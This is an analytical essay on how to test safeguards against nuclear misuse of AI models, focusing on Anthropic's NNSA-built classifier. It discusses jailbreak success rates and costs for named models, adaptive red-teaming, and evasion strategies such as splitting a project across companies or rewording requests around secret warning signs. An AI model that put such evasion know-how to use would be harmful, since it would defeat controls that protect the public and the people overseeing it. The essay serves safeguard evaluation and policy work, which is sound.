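Testing a safeguard on fixed prompts, however many, cannot establish an upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success, because the attacker can search for prompts that the safeguard misses. If the safeguard misses one prompt in a million, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

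*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and resistance to attack as separate properties. It tests a system first with plain harmful prompts and then with the same prompts altered by known jailbreak techniques. Two systems that do equally well on the plain prompts can do very differently on the altered ones. The benchmark covers only known techniques, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls measuring resistance to new kinds of attack an active research area.

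The best available test is to pay skilled people to keep attacking the safeguard and to report how long they take to succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests paying testers large rewards for success and choosing people who don't own shares in the developer. It also suggests replacing contractors who do much worse than the others, because unmotivated testers make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

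The effort needed to jailbreak a model also has to be measured separately for nuclear requests, because it can vary by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

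The most relevant recent results come from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on chemical, biological, explosive and cyber requests, and on a combined category of radiological and nuclear requests. It used 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one category.

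| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | only a lower limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | only a lower limit |

Cost to first success is more useful than a pass rate because anyone can compare a cost, such as $58, with what a terrorist group could spend. For the two models that withstood the attacks, Timm and colleagues calculate a minimum cost and say the true cost could be far higher. But that minimum applies only to their method of attack. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

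Their grading may also have missed some successful attacks. The automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbroken answers that people recognised. If they missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal.

Strong assurance requires many hours of red-teaming. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, and the developer wants to show that an attacker with 1,000 hours has less than a 10% chance of finding one. The rate must then be below one per 9,500 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 28,400 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak. That is 14 years of full-time work for one person, or a year for a team of 14. The calculation also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers. A government could hire more skilled people, and in February 2026 the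 UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Scoring whole projects

Since a harmful project can consist of harmless-looking messages, the testers should also attempt complete projects, such as planning a theft of material or solving a series of problems in a production plant. They should be free to divide the work among several conversations, accounts and AI agents. The score is how much of the project they finish before somebody stops them.

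Testing a safeguard on a whole project can make it look better or worse than testing it on single messages. If a classifier flags only 30% of the messages in a harmful project, and each result is independent of the others, it has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 20 messages. On average, the first flag comes at about the third message. But a classifier that recognises the project only at message 18 may be too late, because the user already has 17 answers.

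The unit in the sample-size table is then a project instead of a prompt. To show that a safeguard misses fewer than one project in ten, as in the example of five groups a year, testers need 29 varied projects with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, they need 299, which may be too many for the few people qualified to design them. Project tests are therefore more realistic than prompt tests but less precise.

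### Unannounced tests in live traffic

A safeguard that works in a test may not be running in the product. To check, a small team could create ordinary-looking accounts and hold harmful conversations through every product and platform that offers the model. The reviewers who handle flags wouldn't know which conversations were tests. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags.

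Testing the whole safeguard measures how much traffic the classifier covers and whether anyone reads its flags. Daily tests on every platform would also reveal within days that a classifier was switched off. Anthropic took eleven months to fix a switched-off classifier that affected its contractors.

The test conversations needn't contain classified information, because the aim is to find out whether the system responds to an obvious case. The developer has to keep a private list of the test accounts so that nobody reports them to the police. This kind of test doesn't show whether real attackers write like the testers.

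### How quickly does anyone respond?

Testing should measure how long a user keeps getting answers after being flagged. If a reviewer opens the flag after five days and the user asks ten questions a day, the user gets about 50 more answers. The developer should report the slow cases as well as the average, since a flag raised on a holiday weekend may go unreviewed for much longer than usual.

Reliability also depends on how long a developer takes to fix a weakness for everyone after discovering it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours and corrects any dangerous deployment within a month. They simulate a sudden universal jailbreak to see whether a month is short enough. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because a misuse attempt takes a long time. A nuclear programme usually takes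 longer still, which gives the developer more time. But users keep any answers they received before the fix.

A fast response in a drill doesn't show that the detector finds the right cases.

### Testing again after every change

A developer should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the classifier or the product. GovAI recommends reporting on each major way of deploying a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A company with three models, each on four platforms, may therefore have 12 systems to assess.

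Repeating every test after each small update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to run the live-traffic tests continuously, try a few hundred fresh prompts after each update, and repeat the full red-team exercise when a new model or a new kind of product appears. Even then, the results don't cover jailbreaks that people discover later.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could combine such results into a safety case. Their example covers a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-team member tries to get the safeguarded model to answer them. The results for each member are plotted as a curve showing how many requests the model has answered after each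 hour.

During this exercise, when the developer would normally close a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty.

An uplift model then converts time into harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a success. The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying and how the chance of success grows with time. The safeguards enter through one equation:

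p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice using the unguarded model makes Q requests per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. So a novice using the guarded model reaches the same chance of success later than one using the unguarded model, and some people give up before then.

In an invented example, 100 people a year start an attempt, and anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of success. Finishing takes 200 requests to the model.

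| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Unguarded model | 100 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Safeguards that cost half a day per request | 200 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Universal jailbreak found after 20 days | 120 | 25% | 0.25 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.26 successes a year. The safeguards cut this uplift by 77%, to 0.06. But if each person can find a universal jailbreak in 20 days and use it for every request, the uplift is 0.21, a reduction of only 19%. The whole effort curve therefore matters, not just the time to the first harmful answer.

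The method improves on a pass rate alone because it connects a test result to a decision. Clymer and colleagues also make their assumptions explicit, including that attempts are independent, that safeguards don't change which requests people make, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk.

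Red-teaming can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. These estimates are the weakest part of the calculation, which Clymer and colleagues describe as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

The example also covers the wrong actor for much of the nuclear problem. A lone novice without fissile material has almost no chance of success however long he tries, so every row of the table would be close to zero. A government might keep working for years, so it would finish in all four situations and the calculation would show no uplift, even though finishing 200 days sooner could help it avoid discovery. A nuclear version would need to include getting the material and the risk of getting caught.

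### What carries over from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have quantified this kind of argument for half a century. They estimate how often something will go wrong at a reactor and how likely each protective layer is to fail, then multiply. A common benchmark is serious damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They also use some of the same sample sizes, for example when they run an accident simulation 59 times to support a claim about 95% of cases at 95% confidence.

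Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and a separate backup fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 2 million years. If one generator failure in 20 also disables the backup, the plant loses all power about once in 340,000 years. Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure and try to use layers that work in different ways. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators.

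AI developers can adopt much of this discipline by setting a limit in advance, investigating shared weaknesses and retesting after changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that safety-critical industries document what they have done about each remaining risk and have a named person or organisation decide whether to accept it. Researchers have begun to judge AI companies by similar standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

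Estimating reliability from failure rates works poorly for AI safeguards. An attacker can look for a request that gets past every layer, whereas a generator's failure isn't designed to defeat the backup. Engineers can also use years of records on pumps and generators, while past attacks may be a poor guide to a new jailbreak. The rate of attacks is also unstable, because publishing a jailbreak may encourage more people to try.

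Nuclear security is a better comparison because it deals with human attackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to stop, and it stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. This closely resembles a threat model followed by adaptive red-teaming. The mock attacks show whether the guards can stop a specified attacker, but they don't estimate how often real attacks will happen.

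### The nuclear classifier measured against this programme

The table compares the eight kinds of test with the public evidence on the classifier Anthropic built with the NNSA. "Not shown" means no result is public, although one may exist.

| Test | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and acceptable uplift | Not shown | An earlier threshold mentioned state programmes, but Anthropic has published no nuclear threat model or limit on remaining uplift |
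| Model without safeguards | Not shown | The NNSA tested Claude, but its results and the settings it used are not public |
| Held-out prompts from independent experts | Partly shown | More than 300 synthetic prompts, based on examples from the NNSA, which also chose the warning signs |
| Adaptive red-teaming with a stated budget | Not shown | Results exist for Anthropic's other classifiers, with no separate nuclear figure |
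| Whole projects | Not shown | Anthropic reviews related flagged conversations together, but has published no test of complete projects |
| Unannounced tests in live traffic | Partly shown | The classifier flagged prompts from a red team that didn't know about it, but Anthropic gave no count |
| Response time | Not shown | None |
| Retests after changes | Not shown | Anthropic repeated its test during development, but has published no later result |

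The prompts from independent experts and the test of the unguarded model would need the government's help. Anthropic could do most of the live-traffic and response-time testing alone. It could start by publishing how many concerning prompts its red team sent and how many of them the classifier flagged.

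## Who can check a developer's claim?

Nobody outside government can fully check a developer's claim about nuclear weapons, and the American and British bodies best placed to do so need the developer's cooperation. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but it doesn't have American nuclear secrets.

Readers can't check the nuclear classifier's 94.8% detection rate themselves, because the public sees neither the test prompts nor the NNSA's list. Anthropic ran the test and published the result. The NNSA confirmed the labels, but it can't explain why a particular prompt is concerning without revealing part of its list. Readers therefore have to trust two organisations that built the classifier together and both want it to work.

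An ordinary auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could check the parts of the claim that don't depend on secrets, such as how much traffic the classifier covers and how long flags wait for a reviewer. Only someone with a clearance could judge whether the warning signs cover the main routes to a weapon, or whether the unguarded model gives real help with design. Checking for help with theft or sabotage falls between the two. The security of a nuclear site is also sensitive, but Case Lackner and Kara point out that developers can make progress on it without discussing the details of a weapon.

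### The possible checkers

| Checker | Nuclear secrets | Independence | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and its laboratories | Yes | Helped build the classifier | No, tests by agreement |
| CAISI | Only through other agencies | Also promotes American AI | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Possibly, through British weapons scientists | Outside the US government | No |
| Cleared outside auditors | If the government shares them | Depends on who pays | Only if a law or contract provides it |
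| Academics | No | Strong | No |
| European Commission | Not the American ones | Strong | Yes |

The NNSA and its laboratories know the most, but they are not fully independent. The NNSA helped build the classifier, so when it approves the classifier, it is partly approving its own work. The government is also a customer of the companies it checks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, while it was in dispute with Anthropic. NNSA scientists may well judge every model fairly, whatever their superiors think of its developer, but outsiders can't confirm this while the results are secret.

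CAISI can't grade answers on weapon design alone, because its job is to lead unclassified evaluations. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its work on standards concentrates on cyber security, biosecurity and the misuse of chemical technologies. It could organise a nuclear test with the Department of Energy, with which the government expects it to work closely. But the government also wants CAISI to make American AI more competitive, which could make it awkward to publish bad news about an American company. (It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as Anthropic notes.)

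The UK AI Security Institute has a long public record of testing companies' safeguards by attacking them, and it doesn't answer to the American president. Britain also has its own weapons scientists and has exchanged nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. A British test could therefore provide a real second opinion. However, the institute's published work on weapons is mostly about biology and chemistry, and it relies on companies to give it access.

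Outside auditors with security clearances would probably add the most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a similar concentration of roles in the government's cyber testing, where the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers.

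That remedy is harder to apply to nuclear weapons because the NNSA oversees the federally funded centres that know most about them: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. But one laboratory could check another's work on a classifier, as Los Alamos and Livermore have long checked each other's weapon designs.

Academics are free to publish criticism but have the least access to information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores Anthropic on what it discloses. The company earned a point on three of the first 18 questions, which are about training data. It declined to name its main public datasets, calling the information proprietary. Academics can study harmless stand-ins, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, but this shows whether a method can work, not whether a company has applied it well to nuclear weapons. They also can't test the nuclear classifier from an ordinary account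 if it still only flags conversations, because users don't see the flags.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's first framework tracked nuclear weapons together with chemical, biological and radiological threats. For the o1 model, OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear experts question a version without refusal training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved "Nuclear and Radiological" from the tracked categories to the research categories. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for research categories, but it promises to measure risk before each major release only for tracked ones.

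OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The route to severe harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible. OpenAI bases its explanation for the change on the other criteria, pointing out that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

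The difficulty of obtaining nuclear material is a good reason to expect few successful attempts. The difficulty of measuring a risk is a weaker reason to track it less closely, because it doesn't make the risk smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes OpenAI, also thinks companies can study part of the problem without classified or sensitive information, and it wants to design tests of abilities related to nuclear security that use none.

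OpenAI's definition of the nuclear risk also includes a model that significantly speeds up a nuclear programme "while remaining undetected". Such a programme could belong to a government with money, engineers and a factory, which would face a lower material barrier than a terrorist. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticises defending only against threats one can describe in detail. He was mainly concerned about autonomous AI, but the criticism applies to nuclear weapons too.

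OpenAI's models still have nuclear safeguards after the change. The company says it trains them not to help with high-risk questions about building weapons, and that it tests these refusals. It also says it will consult the US government and strengthen its safeguards if a model becomes able to give serious nuclear help. But it promises to seek outside tests of a model's abilities, when they are "available and feasible", only for the tracked categories. For cyber security, by contrast, OpenAI plans to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra's abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

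This may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new framework after Astra neared a critical cyber threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes plans for closer monitoring and earlier safeguards, but mentions no plan to resume tracking nuclear risk.

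The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 policy name only chemical and biological weapons, so a finding that Claude could help with a nuclear weapon would not trigger either one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, partly because Opus 5.5 is better at biology research that someone could misuse. Anthropic's public summaries of these models describe no similar adjustment for nuclear ability.

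Other developers handled nuclear weapons differently in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind set a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group. Meta set thresholds for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for nuclear weapons. xAI's framework is meant to prevent harm from weapons of mass destruction in general, but the tests it lists cover biology, chemistry and cyber security.

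Developers also reserve the right to change their standards. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't make OpenAI's model look harmless. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's and share information to support that claim. An internal advisory group recommends such changes, OpenAI's leaders decide on them and a board committee oversees the decisions, so no outsider has to approve them.

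### What the law requires

The European and state laws below cover nuclear misuse, while the federal measures concentrate on other dangers.

| Rule | Does it reach nuclear misuse? | Who tests the safeguard? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The developer, and the Commission can run its own tests | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
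| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | The developer, which describes its own testing | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The developer, much as in California | From January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Its classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities | Nobody, since the benchmark measures the model's abilities | Since June 2026, voluntary |
| White House accord | Not named among its main threats | The developer and outside assessors | Since September 2026, voluntary |

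The EU rules are the strongest. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and test their models by attacking them. The European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine the developer. It also employs inspectors of civilian nuclear material, who could help judge whether a model would help someone steal or divert that material. But the Commission can't make the NNSA hand over its warning signs, so it would have trouble judging how well the classifier covers weapon design.

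California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. It counts expert-level help with a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't guarantee that an expert with a security clearance will examine the model. New York's law is similar.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, shows how little a legal duty may change in practice. It lists nuclear weapons among serious risks and counts any incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people. It sorts models into three tiers by how much they help with weapons. The top two tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, so a model that greatly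 helped a nuclear programme would not reach either tier on that basis. OpenAI gives the same reasons as in 2025 and says it will keep working on nuclear threat models. A regulator could reasonably ask for more, but it would need expert advice on what to request.

Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary system that lets the government examine some AI models for up to 30 days before they are released to trusted partners. The government uses a classified benchmark to identify which models it wants to examine, and the Federation of American Scientists says this benchmark measures cyber abilities. A model with ordinary hacking skills and unusual nuclear ability could therefore be missed, although models good at one kind of technical work are often good at others. The Energy Department could presumably use the 30 days to test a model on nuclear questions if the developer agreed.

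President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the accord in September 2026. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, commission independent assessments and send the auditors' reports to a board committee. It lists cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems as needing safeguards. An auditor could still examine nuclear misuse, but the company would choose and pay the auditor, who might have no security clearance.

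More rules may follow. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a new White House task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. The task force's subjects include cyber security and biosecurity.

### Has anyone else adopted the classifier?

No other company appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or the NNSA's list. In August 2025, Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that others could build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". That wording suggests Anthropic offered a method, and each company would still have to ask the NNSA for the list.

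The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for shared threat models, tests and safeguards. In January 2026, the Forum mentioned classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but it didn't name any company that had adopted Anthropic's classifier. The Forum releases material from the workstream only after experts have reviewed it for dangerous information, so a company may have adopted the classifier without saying so.

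Even full adoption within the Forum would leave gaps. Axios lists the Forum's members as Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The list does not include the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the NNSA would be unlikely to share its warning signs with them. Anyone running an open-weight model privately could also omit the classifier.

### One list or several?

A shared list makes it harder to avoid monitoring by switching companies. Suppose four companies offer equally helpful models and only one monitors nuclear conversations. Someone who wants to misuse a model and knows this will use one of the other three. If all four adopt a classifier that misses 5% of harmful projects, the people behind the other 95% can no longer switch to an unmonitored company.

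The disadvantage is that all four companies now have the same blind spot. Whether separate lists would be better depends on how the attacker behaves. Suppose each company has its own list, each list misses 5% of projects, and the misses are independent:

- An attacker who divides a project among all four companies, each of which sees enough to recognise it, escapes every classifier with a probability of 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. With a shared list, the probability is 5%.
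- An attacker who can try one company after another without consequences has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or roughly 19%, chance of finding at least one that misses the project. With a shared list, the chance is again 5%.

Separate lists of warning signs are much better than a shared list if one company's flag stops the whole project, but worse if the attacker can switch to another company. Companies would benefit most from separate lists if they also warned each other about dangerous users, but this raises privacy problems because most flags may be false. A practical compromise is for every company to use the NNSA's list as a minimum and add its own warning signs.

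A shared list also spreads false alarms. If one of its warning signs wrongly matches a common question in reactor engineering, every chatbot that uses the list may flag a student who asks it. Each company that holds the list also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The NNSA has a good reason to keep its warning signs private. Someone who knew them could reword a request to avoid them, and might also get hints about which technical problems matter most. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When Axios misreported which conversations made up the classifier's 5.2% miss rate, it could correct its article because the meaning of the figure was public. If the NNSA's list leaves out a route to a weapon, very few people could notice.

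More reviewers with security clearances would help. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing a missing route, a panel of five has about an 83% chance of noticing it (1 − 0.7⁵). Reviewers trained in the same laboratory would probably overlook some of the same things, so the panel should include people from outside the group that wrote the list.

In Gault's WIRED article, Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to sensitive national security data at all. The worry is reasonable, since AI companies want training data, outsiders can't inspect what they train on, and holding secrets makes a company a target for spies.

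The arrangement between Anthropic and the NNSA partly addresses her point, because the government did not share its secrets and Anthropic did not share its users' conversations. As a result, though, neither side could check the classifier against both real conversations and classified knowledge.

Giving Anthropic's engineers more secrets might improve the classifier, but it would make Khlaaf's worry more serious. Giving a cleared auditor access to both sides would avoid much of that difficulty, as long as the auditor couldn't pass secrets to the company or users' conversations to the government. The auditor could then publish the number of prompts, the error rates for broad categories of misuse and the number of missing routes it found, but not the warning signs.
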